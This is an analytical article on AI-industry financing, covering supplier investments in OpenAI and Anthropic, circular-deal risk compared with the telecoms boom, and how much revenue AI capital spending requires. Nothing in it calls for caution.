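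Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is the oldest, and OpenAI received most of the money long ago. By the end of September 2025, Microsoft had paid $11.6bn of the $13bn it had committed. A month later OpenAI restructured, leaving Microsoft with about 27% of the company alongside the $250bn cloud contract. OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft were $17.2bn in 2025, more than Microsoft's total investment commitment. Microsoft also records a share of OpenAI's losses in its own results, which offsets some of the profit on its sales to OpenAI.

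### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic's prospectus makes its suppliers' payments much easier to follow.

| Supplier | Known payments for shares and notes, $bn | Still available, $bn | What releases the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 18 | 15 | Compute-capacity milestones |
| Google | at least 20 | 10 | Revenue targets and terms in compute contracts |
| Nvidia | 10 | | |
| AMD | 2.5 | 2.5 | Delivery and use of AMD's chips |
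| Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft | 1 each in the listing | | |
| TSMC | 0.5 | | |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports the $18bn figure from Amazon's filing. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the conditions on Amazon's and Google's money. Amazon releases its remaining $15bn in steps of $5bn as it and Anthropic reach agreed amounts of compute.

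Adding up the announced amounts would count some of this money twice. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, points out that Google's $10bn purchase in November used up half of the $20bn it had already offered. AMD's $2.5bn came out of an earlier promise of up to $5bn. Together they turned $12.5bn of promised financing into cash without adding to the total. The funding round that Anthropic (2026) announced in May also included $15bn that cloud companies had promised earlier.

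Nvidia appears to have taken about a year to pay for an agreed investment in Anthropic. Its quarterly report for the period to October 2025 mentioned an agreement to invest up to $10bn. In September 2026, the Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic’s mega IPO, sources say* (2026) described a possible $10bn purchase, and Nvidia paid that sum in November. Cape Fear Advisors treat the agreement and the purchase as the same $10bn, but call this their own inference.

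Amazon's gains are by far the largest. At the end of September it valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7bn, more than twice the $110bn that Anthropic has committed to spend with it, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026 alone, it marked up its Anthropic preferred shares by $50.5bn, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Amazon excludes such gains from its operating income.

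### How much backlog depends on two customers

Suppliers report their contracted backlog, the revenue they have under contract but haven't yet earned, as evidence of demand. Most of the AI backlog comes from two buyers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4bn of signed compute contracts for OpenAI and $671.5bn for Anthropic. Microsoft, the third-largest buyer, has $70.9bn. The tracker counts every contract at its maximum value, including Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, which Anthropic can leave next year.

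| Supplier | Contracts with the two developers, $bn | Supplier's backlog, $bn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about 300 (OpenAI) | 523 (November 2025) | 57% |
| Amazon | 248 (both) | about 474 (March 2026, plus Anthropic's new contract) | 52% |
| Microsoft | about 280 (OpenAI) | 625 (December 2025) | 45% |
| Alphabet | 121 (Anthropic) | over 460 (March 2026) | 26% |

Only Microsoft's share is the company's own figure. The others are estimates made by dividing a contract's full value by a backlog from a different date, and the backlogs have changed since. Alphabet's share is the least certain because an earlier press report put Anthropic's commitment to Google at $200bn, which would raise the share to 43%. Zinner could not establish whether the two figures cover the same agreements.

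A developer can account for a large share of a supplier's backlog but a small share of its current sales. Cape Fear Advisors divided Anthropic's average yearly commitment to each supplier by that supplier's revenue, and got 4.1% for Alphabet, 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon. Without Anthropic, these three companies would keep nearly all of their present business but lose much of the growth they are building data centres for. The same calculation gives 39% for Broadcom and 63% for SpaceX, so losing Anthropic would hurt them immediately.

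Oracle's contract with OpenAI looks the hardest to collect on. Press reports describe it as $300bn over about five years from 2027, or about $60bn a year, while OpenAI's entire run rate was about $50bn in November. OpenAI hasn't published the contract's cancellation terms, whereas AIStockWire counts $441.7bn of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable.

### The telecoms comparison

Around 2000, the equipment makers Lucent, Nortel and Motorola lent phone and internet companies the money to buy their equipment. They booked the sales as revenue and later wrote off the loans. By 2000, Lucent had promised customers about $8bn of such financing, roughly a quarter of its annual sales. It had agreed to lend up to $2bn to one customer, the wireless network company Winstar, which went bankrupt in April 2001.

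AI suppliers are exposed to the same double loss. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund called it "wrong-way risk", because a supplier's stake in a customer loses value just when the customer's orders are in doubt. In a small example that month, CoreWeave's shares fell 8% during the day, Oracle's 6% and Nvidia's 3% when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's run rate was $50bn, not $70bn (Cape Fear Advisors, *Adding It Up*, 2026).

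Francis reports that Nvidia held $99bn of its customers' shares in July 2026, up from about $7bn a year earlier. That is about a quarter of Nvidia's annualised revenue, and Lucent's loan promises were a similar share of its revenue. But the $99bn includes gains since Nvidia bought the shares, so it would lose less than that in cash if they all became worthless.

Unlike Lucent's loans to Winstar, most of the money that suppliers invest in AI companies buys shares. Winstar had to repay Lucent on fixed dates, but Anthropic never has to repay Nvidia's investment, so that investment can't push Anthropic into default. The supplier takes more risk, though, because shareholders are paid last in a bankruptcy.

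Broadcom's $42bn of notes are closer to what Lucent did, because Anthropic can never draw them in cash. Rijo found this in the contract. The notes can replace part of the chip rent, which is about $125.2bn over five years, so Broadcom could hold notes instead of cash for about a third of it.

Another difference is how much customers use the equipment. Much of the fibre-optic cable that telecoms companies laid in the boom stayed unused for years, while AI accelerators have mostly been busy since they were switched on. December's report of unsold servers has weakened this argument since the summer.

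Defenders also point to rising sales to outside customers. According to Zinner, these sales have brought Anthropic's compute bill down from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later. But rising sales are not enough. Winstar's sales were also growing quickly when it failed, yet its revenue did not cover its costs and debts.

Anthropic therefore resembles the telecoms borrowers much less than it did in early 2025. OpenAI resembles them more, because its run rate stayed flat from September to November, its costs far exceed its revenue, and suppliers pledged most of the money in its latest large funding round.

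### Are suppliers just sharing the risk?

Suppliers say they are sharing risk in a growing market. A chip maker knows the market better than most lenders and profits if it grows, so it makes sense for the chip maker to share the risk a developer takes by reserving compute early. Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2026 that such deals weren't circular, because Nvidia puts "a little bit of money in" and gets a lot back.

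His argument depends on the supplier's money being a small part of what the developer spends. This is mostly true for Anthropic. The seven suppliers' $26.0bn was 22% of the $119.5bn raised in the listing and is about 3% of Anthropic's total commitments, though it is 37% of the bill for the first year. "A little bit" is the wrong description for OpenAI, because suppliers pledged two-thirds of its $122bn round.

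The word "sharing" is also generous, because an investor normally reduces risk by owning things that don't all fail together. A supplier that already depends on a developer's orders and then buys its shares becomes more exposed to the same company. That can still be a good investment, and Amazon's has done extremely well, but it makes the supplier's future less certain.

Suppliers may also change their minds. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and Substrate's *The AI money loop* (2026) suggests that Nvidia's new leadership may reassess its commitments. A developer should count only money it has received or that a contract obliges the supplier to pay.

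### Checking whether customers cover the bill

A reader can test a developer without deciding who is right about circular deals:

1. Start with the developer's revenue for a period.
2. Subtract what its suppliers and investors paid it as customers, and any commission that cloud partners kept.
3. Leave out money from selling shares, borrowing, or issuing notes to a supplier.
4. Divide the result by the supplier's bill for the same period, including any rent the developer paid in notes.

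A result below 1 means that someone other than the customers paid part of the bill.

| Developer and period | Money from customers, $bn | Bill, $bn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025, all compute | about 1.2 | about 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026, all compute | about 30.5 | 18.8 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI, 2025, Microsoft only | about 11.9 | 17.2 | 0.7 |

For OpenAI, the calculation subtracts the $1.17bn that Microsoft and SoftBank paid it as customers. Anthropic's 2026 figure subtracts commissions of about 8% of revenue, but not what Amazon, Google and Microsoft pay for Claude for their own use, because Anthropic hasn't published that amount. If those purchases exceeded $11.7bn, or 35% of Anthropic's revenue, the money from its other customers wouldn't cover its compute bill. That seems unlikely, since many businesses buy Claude through the cloud companies'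 marketplaces.

OpenAI's 2026 compute bill isn't public, so the test can only be applied roughly, using total spending. The company expects $35bn of revenue and $45bn of cash burn, so it should spend about $80bn, with customers covering around 44%. Nvidia's $30bn and the unconditional $15bn from Amazon together equal the expected burn. Money from different investors is pooled, so nobody can say that the suppliers' money covered the burn, but without it OpenAI would have had to find $45bn elsewhere.

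The same test works on forecasts. If Anthropic's revenue were only $82bn in the year to September 2027, it would fall short by about $17bn, which the $26.0bn from the seven suppliers would more than cover. Some of the suppliers would then be receiving rent paid from their own investment.

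## How to work out the revenue the spending requires

A developer's revenue from customers can cover its whole compute bill even when that bill doesn't cover the data-centre owners' costs, because owners can charge only what the market will pay. Calculating the revenue the spending requires therefore means starting with the cost of the chips and buildings and working up to what customers would have to pay.

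### What the owner has to charge

A year's rent has to pay for the wear on the chips and the building, for the running costs, and for a return on the money invested. The return is what investors expect to earn for putting their money into this site instead of something else. The table works it out for the one-gigawatt example site, which cost $50bn, in billions of dollars a year:

| | Chips last six years | Chips last four years |
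|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of the equipment ($40bn) | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Depreciation of the building ($10bn over 20 years) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Running costs | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10% return on $50bn | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Rent the owner needs | 13.7 | 17.0 |

This calculation uses $1.5bn for running costs, instead of the $1bn used for this site earlier, to allow for repairs, insurance and property tax as well as electricity and staff.

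The $5bn return already includes interest, so adding interest as a separate cost would count it twice. If lenders put up $40bn of the $50bn at 8%, they receive $3.2bn of the $5bn, which leaves $1.8bn for the owner on its own $10bn.

Economists call the required return plus depreciation the user cost of capital. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses the standard rule that a firm keeps investing until it expects the last dollar of capital to earn just its user cost. On the example site, the yearly user cost is 24% of the purchase price with six-year chips and 31% with four-year chips. An office building that lasts 40 years would need to earn about 12.5% a year for the same 10% return, so an AI data centre has to earn much more per dollar than most property.

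The rent depends more on how long the chips last than on the required return. Shortening their life from six years to four adds $3.3bn, as much as raising the required return from 10% to almost 17%.

The table applies a 10% return to the full $50bn every year, which is simple but overstates the rent the owner needs. Part of each year's rent pays back the investment, so the owner has less money tied up as the site ages. With six-year chips, the amount still tied up averages about $32bn over the six years, and a 10% return on that is $3.2bn a year instead of $5bn. The rent needed falls to $11.9bn a year, or $15.4bn with four-year chips. The table's simpler figures are closer to the truth for an owner that waits a year for its site to open, because its money earns nothing in the meantime.

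The $12bn rent used earlier for the example site is in line with what Tunguz estimates developers pay. It is just enough to give the owner a 10% return if the chips earn full rent for six years. If they earn it for only four, the owner gets back what it paid for the chips but earns no return.

Both versions also assume that the rent stays the same every year, which a long contract can guarantee. If the owner rents at market prices and those fall by 23% a year, it would have to charge about $19bn in the first year to earn 10% over six years, because the rent would fall to about $5bn by the sixth.

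The price of the site is uncertain too. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a gigawatt site costs about $41bn, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. At that price the owner needs about $10.9bn a year with six-year chips, a fifth less than in the table. But in the paper's March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh assumed that accelerators would use only about 70% of the capacity, at $40m a megawatt. Equipment to fill the whole gigawatt at that price would cost $40bn, the same as at the example site.

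### What customers have to pay

A developer's revenue has to cover staff, marketing, partners' commissions and profit as well as rent. If rent takes half of that revenue, customers have to pay twice the rent, or about $27bn a year for the example site with six-year chips and $34bn with four-year chips.

It is reasonable to assume that compute takes half of revenue at a developer that makes a modest profit. Compute took 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and other costs took 34%, excluding the donation charge. At 58%, the customers would need to pay only $24bn or $29bn, but Anthropic would keep 8 cents of each dollar as operating profit. If compute took half and other costs stayed at 34%, it would keep 16 cents.

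The share is much smaller when users buy AI through software companies instead of directly from the developer. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, reports that the research firm Gartner expects no more than 30% of the revenue from AI software, services and consumer products to reach the owners of the infrastructure. At 30%, users would have to pay $46bn or $57bn a year for the example site. That would also pay for much besides AI, such as the legal database that comes with an AI research tool.

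### From one site to a year of spending

Dividing the required annual revenue by the $50bn price gives a rule of thumb. For every dollar of capex, developers' customers have to pay about 55 cents a year if chips last six years, or 68 cents if they last four.

Goldman Sachs forecasts AI capital spending by taking Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's data-centre sales and adding the cost of the buildings and power the chips would need. Its baseline is $765bn in 2026, rising to $1.6 trillion a year. By the rule of thumb, customers would have to pay about $420bn or $520bn a year for as long as the chips last to cover the 2026 spending alone.

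The revenue required depends on how much of the spending a reader attributes to AI. Wachter and Wachter add up spending forecasts for 2026 by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle and get $755bn. The same five companies spent $155bn in 2022, before the boom, on warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services. Subtracting that as a rough allowance for spending that would have happened anyway leaves $600bn, which would require $330bn or $410bn in revenue a year.

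The total also leaves out the companies that rent chips to the hyperscalers. Wachter and Wachter find that xAI and four neoclouds spent another $38bn in 2025. Adding this to the total doesn't count any chips twice, because a hyperscaler that rents from a neocloud records the payments as an operating expense rather than capex.

The machines in use in any year were bought over several years, so the revenue required depends on more than one year's capex. Above the 2022 level, the five companies spent $71bn in 2024 and $226bn in 2025, and adding 2026 brings the total to about $900bn. Once all of the equipment is running, customers will need to pay about $490bn a year if the chips last six years, or $610bn if they last four. Wachter and Wachter estimate 2027 capex at $1.09 trillion, which would add at least another $500bn a year to the revenue required.

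### The published estimates

Since 2023, analysts have published estimates of the required revenue that range from $180bn to $6 trillion a year. Much of that range is due to differences in method.

The best-known early calculation is *AI's $600B Question* (2024), by David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. It doubles Nvidia's expected run-rate revenue, because chips were about half the cost of owning and running a data centre, then doubles the result so that the company using the chips can keep a 50% gross margin. The $600bn total implies that Nvidia's expected run rate was about $150bn.

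Cahn's $600bn is the revenue that each year's capex has to bring in over its whole life, though it is often quoted as yearly revenue. By its chief executive's figures, Nvidia gets about $35bn of the cost of a one-gigawatt site, so Cahn's rule requires the site to bring in $140bn over its life. That is $23bn a year for six years or $35bn a year for four, close to the $27bn and $34bn above.

Nvidia's annualised revenue was roughly $400bn by the summer of 2026, so the same rule now gives a required revenue of $1.6 trillion. OpenAI's revenue was $3.4bn when Cahn wrote, and the company expects $35bn for 2026. The gap between required and actual revenue has grown in dollars, but OpenAI's revenue has grown much faster than the requirement.

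The consulting firm Bain divides capex by the share of revenue that a healthy cloud company spends on it, which is about a quarter. In *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), it estimates that data centres will need $500bn of capex a year by 2030, so the industry would need $2 trillion of annual revenue. Bain found that the industry would still be $800bn short even if companies moved all their own computing to the cloud and also spent their savings from AI on it.

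A year later Bain kept the ratio but tripled its spending forecast. Dina (2026) reports in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031* that Bain now expects capex of $1.5 trillion a year by 2031, which requires $6 trillion of annual revenue if capex is 25% of revenue. This figure depends heavily on the ratio. The industry would need $5 trillion if capex were 30% of revenue, and $7.5 trillion if it were 20%.

Bain's ratio probably overstates the revenue needed in 2031. It suits an industry that has spent $1.5 trillion a year for a long time, but most of the machines running in 2031 will have been bought in earlier years, when spending was lower. If capex grows at a steady rate from Bain's $780bn in 2026 to $1.5 trillion in 2031, it will total about $6.7 trillion over the six years. At 55 cents per dollar of that total, customers would need to pay $3.6 trillion in 2031.

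The difference between $6 trillion and $3.6 trillion matters for Bain's conclusion. Bain expects $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year from existing kinds of AI product and sees about $1.4 trillion more in chatbot advertising, self-driving vehicles, industrial automation and robots, for a total of $2.6 trillion to $3.3 trillion. If $6 trillion is needed, at least $2.7 trillion has to come from products that don't exist yet, and Bain's *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026) argues that higher productivity won't be enough. If $3.6 trillion is needed, the missing amount is between $0.3 trillion and $1 trillion.

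JPMorgan's estimate is far lower. J.P. Morgan Asset Management wrote in January 2026 that a 10% return on "current AI investments" could require $650bn of revenue a year, or $35 a month from every iPhone user. According to the bank's original research note, quoted by Tom's Hardware, the $650bn is the annual revenue needed for that return on the investments it modelled through 2030, and the revenue has to continue "into perpetuity".

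JPMorgan's $650bn estimate seems too low. The bank's asset managers mention estimates that the buildout could pass $5 trillion. If JPMorgan modelled something close to that, a 10% return would take $500bn and leave $150bn for everything else, but replacing the equipment every six years would alone cost more than $500bn a year. The estimate could be right only if JPMorgan modelled a much smaller investment, or if the $650bn is what remains after the owners have paid for electricity and new chips. Fortune (2026) also reported JPMorgan's forecast of hyperscaler capex for 2026 as $650bn, so readers can confuse the two figures.

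Tunguz gets an even lower figure of $180bn a year for $431bn of capex. The calculation spreads the capex over five years, adds 5% interest, and divides the resulting yearly cost of $108bn by 0.60 to allow for a 60% margin. But a company with a 60% margin spends 40 cents of each dollar of revenue on costs, so the right divisor is 0.40 and the answer is $270bn. That figure still leaves out electricity and any return above the interest.

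Gartner adds up the revenue that owners receive over several years. It expects $7.5 trillion of AI capex from 2025 to 2030 and says owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to cover their spending and earn 12%. It forecasts that they will get at most $3.6 trillion, leaving a gap of $4.9 trillion. Hong also gives $4.4 trillion as the total AI revenue expected by 2030, but 30% of that is only $1.3 trillion. The figures would be consistent if $4.4 trillion were the revenue for 2030 alone and $3.6 trillion were 30% of the revenue for all six years.

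The $8.5 trillion seems to be based on owners recovering nearly all their money by the end of 2030, including the price of chips bought that year, which should keep earning until at least 2034. Suppose capex rises from about $0.5 trillion in 2025 to $1.9 trillion in 2030, in line with Gartner's totals. If owners spread the price of each year's chips over the years they are in use, and still earn Gartner's 12%, they would need about $5.3 trillion by the end of 2030 with six-year chips or $6.0 trillion with four-year chips. That reduces the gap to between $1.7 trillion and $2.4 trillion, which is still large. Gartner doesn't expect owners to reach a 12% return before the end of 2032.

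A model from Columbia Business School, where Van Nieuwerburgh works, covers only the United States. EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) reports that the model has 188 gigawatts of new capacity running by 2032, after allowing for cancelled and scaled-back projects. The $3.55 trillion comes to about $19bn a year per gigawatt. The rule of thumb gives the same figure if a site costs $41bn, chips last six years and the return is charged only on the money still tied up, though the Columbia model may work quite differently.

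The last column of the table applies the example site's six-year rule to the spending in each estimate.

| Estimate | Spending | Method | Revenue required | Example site's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, 2024 | $150bn of Nvidia sales | Four times chip sales | $600bn over the chips' life | $700bn over six years |
| Bain, 2025 | $500bn a year | Capex is 25% of revenue | $2tn a year | $1.6tn a year |
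| JPMorgan, 2025 | Perhaps $5tn by 2030 | 10% return for ever | $650bn a year | $2.7tn a year |
| Tunguz, 2026 | $431bn | Five-year life, 5% interest | $180bn a year | $240bn a year |
| Bain, 2026 | $1.5tn a year by 2031 | Capex is 25% of revenue | $6tn a year | $3.6tn a year |
| Gartner, 2026 | $7.5tn, 2025–2030 | 12% return | $8.5tn in total, paid to owners | $5.3tn in total, paid to owners |
| Columbia, 2026 | 188 gigawatts in the US | Revenue once the sites mature | $3.55tn a year | $5.1tn a year |

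Even when estimates use the same method, the yearly revenue required ranges from $240bn to $5.1 trillion, because the estimates cover between one and eight years of capex. A reader who sees a new figure should first check which years of spending it covers, then whether the revenue goes to the data-centre owner or the AI developer.

### When the money comes from advertising

Most of these calculations assume that customers pay for AI. Meta has hardly any AI customers, and it plans to spend about $140bn in 2026, much of it on choosing advertisements and holding people's attention. Because Meta doesn't share the revenue with an outside developer, it needs only the 27 to 34 cents a year per dollar of capex that an owner needs. If all $140bn were for AI, Meta would have to earn an extra $38bn to $48bn a year from advertising.

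Outsiders can't see how much of Meta's advertising growth comes from AI, so the simplest remedy is to leave Meta out of both the spending and the revenue. Excluding its spending above the 2022 level lowers the revenue required for 2024 to 2026 from $490bn–$610bn to $410bn–$510bn. Comparing all five companies' capex with sales of chatbots and coding tools alone overstates the gap.

Alphabet's spending is harder to separate by use, because the same data centres serve Google's search engine and cloud customers such as Anthropic. Only the extra revenue from AI in search counts as a gain. If Google earns $10bn from advertisements beside AI answers but would have earned $9bn from ordinary results, AI has brought in $1bn. The same problem applies to Bain's $100bn to $200bn from chatbots that replace much of web search, since part of that money already pays for search advertising. That part might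 be new revenue for a chatbot's developer but a loss for Google.

AI can also pay for itself by cutting costs. If Amazon's models let its warehouses run with fewer workers, its profit rises, but the savings don't appear as AI revenue. They could be large, but a reader should include them only when a company publishes a figure and explains what it would have spent without AI.

### Today's AI revenue, counted once

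Current revenue is easy to overstate, because one payment can pass through several companies. The law firm's dollar, for example, produced $1.55 of revenue along the chain. Anthropic's $18.8bn of compute and infrastructure costs in the first nine months of 2026 were mostly revenue for its suppliers, so adding Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's AI sales to Anthropic's would count much of that money twice. Microsoft's sales of its Copilot assistant do belong in the total, minus whatever Microsoft pays developers for the models behind it.

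The revenue a site requires and the revenue companies report should be measured at the same point in the chain. The $27bn for the example site is what a developer's customers pay, so it should be compared with developers' sales, counting sales through cloud partners at full price. Anthropic's run rate on that basis was $81bn in October. OpenAI's wider count for September, which included partner sales, was almost $70bn, and its growth has stalled since. Customers were therefore spending about $150bn a year on the two companies' models in the autumn of 2026.

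Most of the chips bought in 2026 had not been running for long by then, and some had not been switched on. Spending above the 2022 level totalled $297bn across 2024 and 2025, which requires $160bn to $200bn a year from customers. OpenAI and Anthropic alone were bringing in 75% to 90% of that, before counting any AI sales by Google, Microsoft or xAI. The older part of the buildout was thus close to earning the revenue it required. But OpenAI and Anthropic shared that capacity with other customers, so these percentages overstate how well the sites that rent to weaker customers were doing.

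A second check is to compare what data-centre owners receive with what they need, which is 27 to 34 cents a year per dollar of capex, or $81bn to $101bn a year for the 2024 and 2025 spending. Anthropic was paying for compute at a rate of about $39bn a year in the third quarter. OpenAI will spend about $80bn in total in 2026, and if nearly all of that went on compute, the two would be paying up to $119bn a year. Owners could therefore be earning their 10% return while the AI companies' customers pay less than the spending requires, because OpenAI's investors are paying part of the rent.

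The 2026 spending raises the required revenue to between $490bn and $610bn a year once all of the chips it buys are running, probably during 2027. That is three to four times what customers were paying the two developers in the autumn. If customers of the other developers were already spending $50bn a year, total customer spending would still have to grow about two and a half to three times. Anthropic's sales grew faster than that in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI's were flat from September to November.

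## How to test trillion-dollar revenue projections against the economy

Customers' spending on AI models would have to grow about two and a half to three times just to pay for the chips companies had bought by the end of 2026. Some people in the industry expect much more growth. In February 2026 Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was hard to see how there wouldn't be "trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030".

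A reader can test a trillion-dollar revenue projection by working out how fast sales would have to grow, comparing the total with what the world already spends on other things, asking who would pay, and considering whether developers could keep the revenue despite competition. The projection can't be checked against accounts because the sales haven't happened yet.

### What each projection measures

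| Who and when | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, February 2026 | "trillions" before 2030 | Yearly revenue, apparently of all AI developers |
| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | $1.1tn in 2028 | Yearly revenue from generative AI across the industry |
| Bain, 2026 | $2.6tn to $3.3tn by 2031 | Yearly revenue from AI, including products that barely exist yet |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | $350bn in 2030 | One company's revenue |
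| OpenAI, reported in December 2026 | $105bn in 2027 | One company's revenue or run rate |
| Anthropic, reported in August 2026 | close to $200bn by the end of the decade | One company's yearly sales |
| Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 | more than $40tn | Wages of the world's knowledge workers |

Amodei was probably talking about the whole industry, since he had just declined to discuss Anthropic's own numbers. On the slowest path he found plausible, revenue reaches the "low hundreds of billions by 2028" and the trillions by 2030. The increase to trillions depends on what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning many copies of an AI that matches the best human experts at intellectual work.

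He was less certain about the steps than about the result. He put about even odds on that AI arriving within one to three years, and thought the revenue might follow one or two years later, or conceivably five. If the AI arrived in early 2029 and the revenue followed two years later, the trillions would come in 2031. He also said that a market of trillions a year could develop even if models never learned on the job as people do, so the revenue may come before every part of the technology is ready.

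OpenAI's $350bn projection for 2030 comes from the presentation that the Financial Times obtained. 鲍 (2026), in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*, gives $36bn as the 2026 figure in the same document, which means growth of 77% a year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) points out that nobody has defined the $105bn for 2027 as either booked revenue or a run rate. If OpenAI meant the run rate it hopes to reach in December 2027, and sales grew steadily from November's $50bn run rate, it would book only about $75bn that year.

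Anthropic's target is more modest than its chief executive's remarks. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company hoped for close to $200bn of annual sales by the end of the decade, which would require growth of only 25% a year from October's run rate. Its compute contracts average about $117bn a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, enough to support annual sales of about $200bn if compute stayed at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter. Anthropic can sign more contracts, but Amodei told Patel that the risk of bankruptcy from ordering too much leaves a developer "supporting hundreds of billions, not trillions".

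OpenAI's and Anthropic's reported revenue targets for 2030 add up to about $550bn. Revenue in the trillions would require several more companies of the same size.

Cape Fear Advisors found a method note in Anthropic's prospectus that defines the $40tn figure as "global knowledge workers' wages", so it isn't a sales forecast. A standard prospectus narrows a market in steps, from everything customers might buy to the part the company could realistically win, but Anthropic stopped at the widest step.

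Galileo Research (2026) quotes a Gartner forecast that the world will spend $2.52tn on AI in 2026. That total can mislead because it includes servers, data centres and services, so much of it is money that AI companies and their suppliers pay out rather than earn from users.

### How fast sales would have to grow

Anthropic's run rate of $81bn and OpenAI's of about $50bn add up to about $131bn. With OpenAI's partner sales and a rough $50bn for other developers, customers' spending comes to around $200bn a year. The growth needed from either starting point is

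yearly growth = (target ÷ starting run rate)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

| Target | From $131bn, by end of 2029 | From $131bn, by end of 2030 | From $200bn, by end of 2029 | From $200bn, by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1tn | 97% | 66% | 71% | 50% |
| $2tn | 148% | 98% | 115% | 78% |
| $3tn | 184% | 119% | 147% | 97% |

Taken literally, Amodei's remark about "trillions" "before 2030" means at least $2tn within about three years, so the whole industry would have to grow 115% a year from $200bn. The targets here are run rates, which are easier to reach than the same amounts in yearly revenue. If revenue grew steadily by 66% a year to reach a run rate of $1tn at the end of 2030, revenue for that year would be about $800bn.

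Hardly any large company has grown that fast. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic with the American technology companies worth more than $1tn. Microsoft grew slowest, from $60bn of revenue to $110bn in ten years, or 6% a year. Alphabet went from $66bn to $350bn, or 18% a year, and Amazon grew fastest, from $61bn to $514bn, or 24% a year.

Nvidia is the best precedent. It had revenue of $130bn in the year to January 2025, almost exactly what the two developers have now. Revenue grew 65% the next year, and by the summer of 2026 Nvidia was selling at a pace of roughly $400bn a year. So a company of this size can sustain the required growth for at least a year and a half, but the developers would have to sustain it for four years to reach $1tn. Nvidia also sells to companies that are building data centres, so its growth is only indirect evidence of how fast the users of AI will spend.

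Constant percentage growth also becomes harder to sustain because it requires a larger dollar increase each year. At 66% a year, the two developers would add $87bn to their combined run rate in the first year and about $400bn in the fourth. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by $5.4bn in the third quarter of 2026, down from $6.8bn in the second, though its sales picked up again in October.

Anthropic's share price is weak evidence for sales of several trillion dollars by 2030, because investors can earn a good return on much less revenue. Cape Fear Advisors calculated a buyer's return at a valuation of $2tn, assuming Anthropic grows at Alphabet's pace for ten years. If next year's revenue is $193bn, the buyer earns 11% to 14% a year, and revenue reaches about $1tn a decade later. If next year's revenue is $82bn, the buyer earns 2% to 5% a year, less than a US government bond pays, and revenue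 reaches only about $430bn. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5tn at its listing price of $83 a share, so buyers at that price could earn somewhat more in either case.

Computing capacity is less of an obstacle to $1tn in annual revenue than to $3tn. If customers pay about $27bn a year for each gigawatt, $1tn requires about 37 gigawatts and $3tn about 110. Amodei estimated that the industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and 30 to 40 in 2027, enough in total for $1tn but not for $3tn. He expected perhaps 300 more in 2029 alone. Van Nieuwerburgh expects a much slower pace, with the United States completing 183 gigawatts by 2032. Even that would require annual investment averaging 3.6% of US GDP from 2025, a larger share than the railways or the highways took.

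### How large a trillion dollars is

| What the world or a company spends or sells in a year | Amount | $1tn as a share | $3tn as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| World GDP | about $120tn | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| US GDP | about $34tn | 3% | 9% |
| World spending on information technology | $6.1tn | 16% | 49% |
| World spending on software | $1.4tn | 70% | 210% |
| Crude oil, at $70 a barrel | $2.6tn | 38% | 115% |
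| Amazon's sales in 2025 | $0.72tn | 140% | 420% |

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts data-centre investment at about $840bn a year, or 2½% of GDP, which implies a US GDP of about $34tn. The technology figures are Gartner's October 2025 forecasts for 2026. The oil figure assumes the world uses a little over 100 million barrels a day.

AI sales of $1tn would be large but not extraordinary. They would exceed Amazon's sales, which took about 25 years to pass $300bn. Sales of $3tn would exceed what the world spends on crude oil and be twice what it now spends on software. The table doesn't rule out $3tn, which is 2.5% of world GDP, because many countries spend a larger share of their GDP on education. The economy will also be larger by 2030, which makes AI's share a little lower. But no new product has reached that size within about eight years of its launch.

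### Why sales and GDP don't compare directly

GDP is the sum of value added, which is each firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. Revenue counts everything a firm sells, including the value its suppliers added, so dividing AI revenue by GDP compares two different things.

Suppose a law firm sells $100m of services and buys $10m of supplies from other firms, so it adds $90m of value. It replaces $4m of staff time with $1m of AI and charges its clients the same. Its value added falls to $89m, because it now buys $11m of supplies, while the AI developer and the developer's suppliers add $1m. AI revenue has risen by $1m and the law firm's profit by $3m, but GDP hasn't changed. If the former staff then find other jobs in which they produce $4m of output, GDP rises by $4m. The same $1m of AI revenue can therefore accompany no GDP gain or a gain four times its size.

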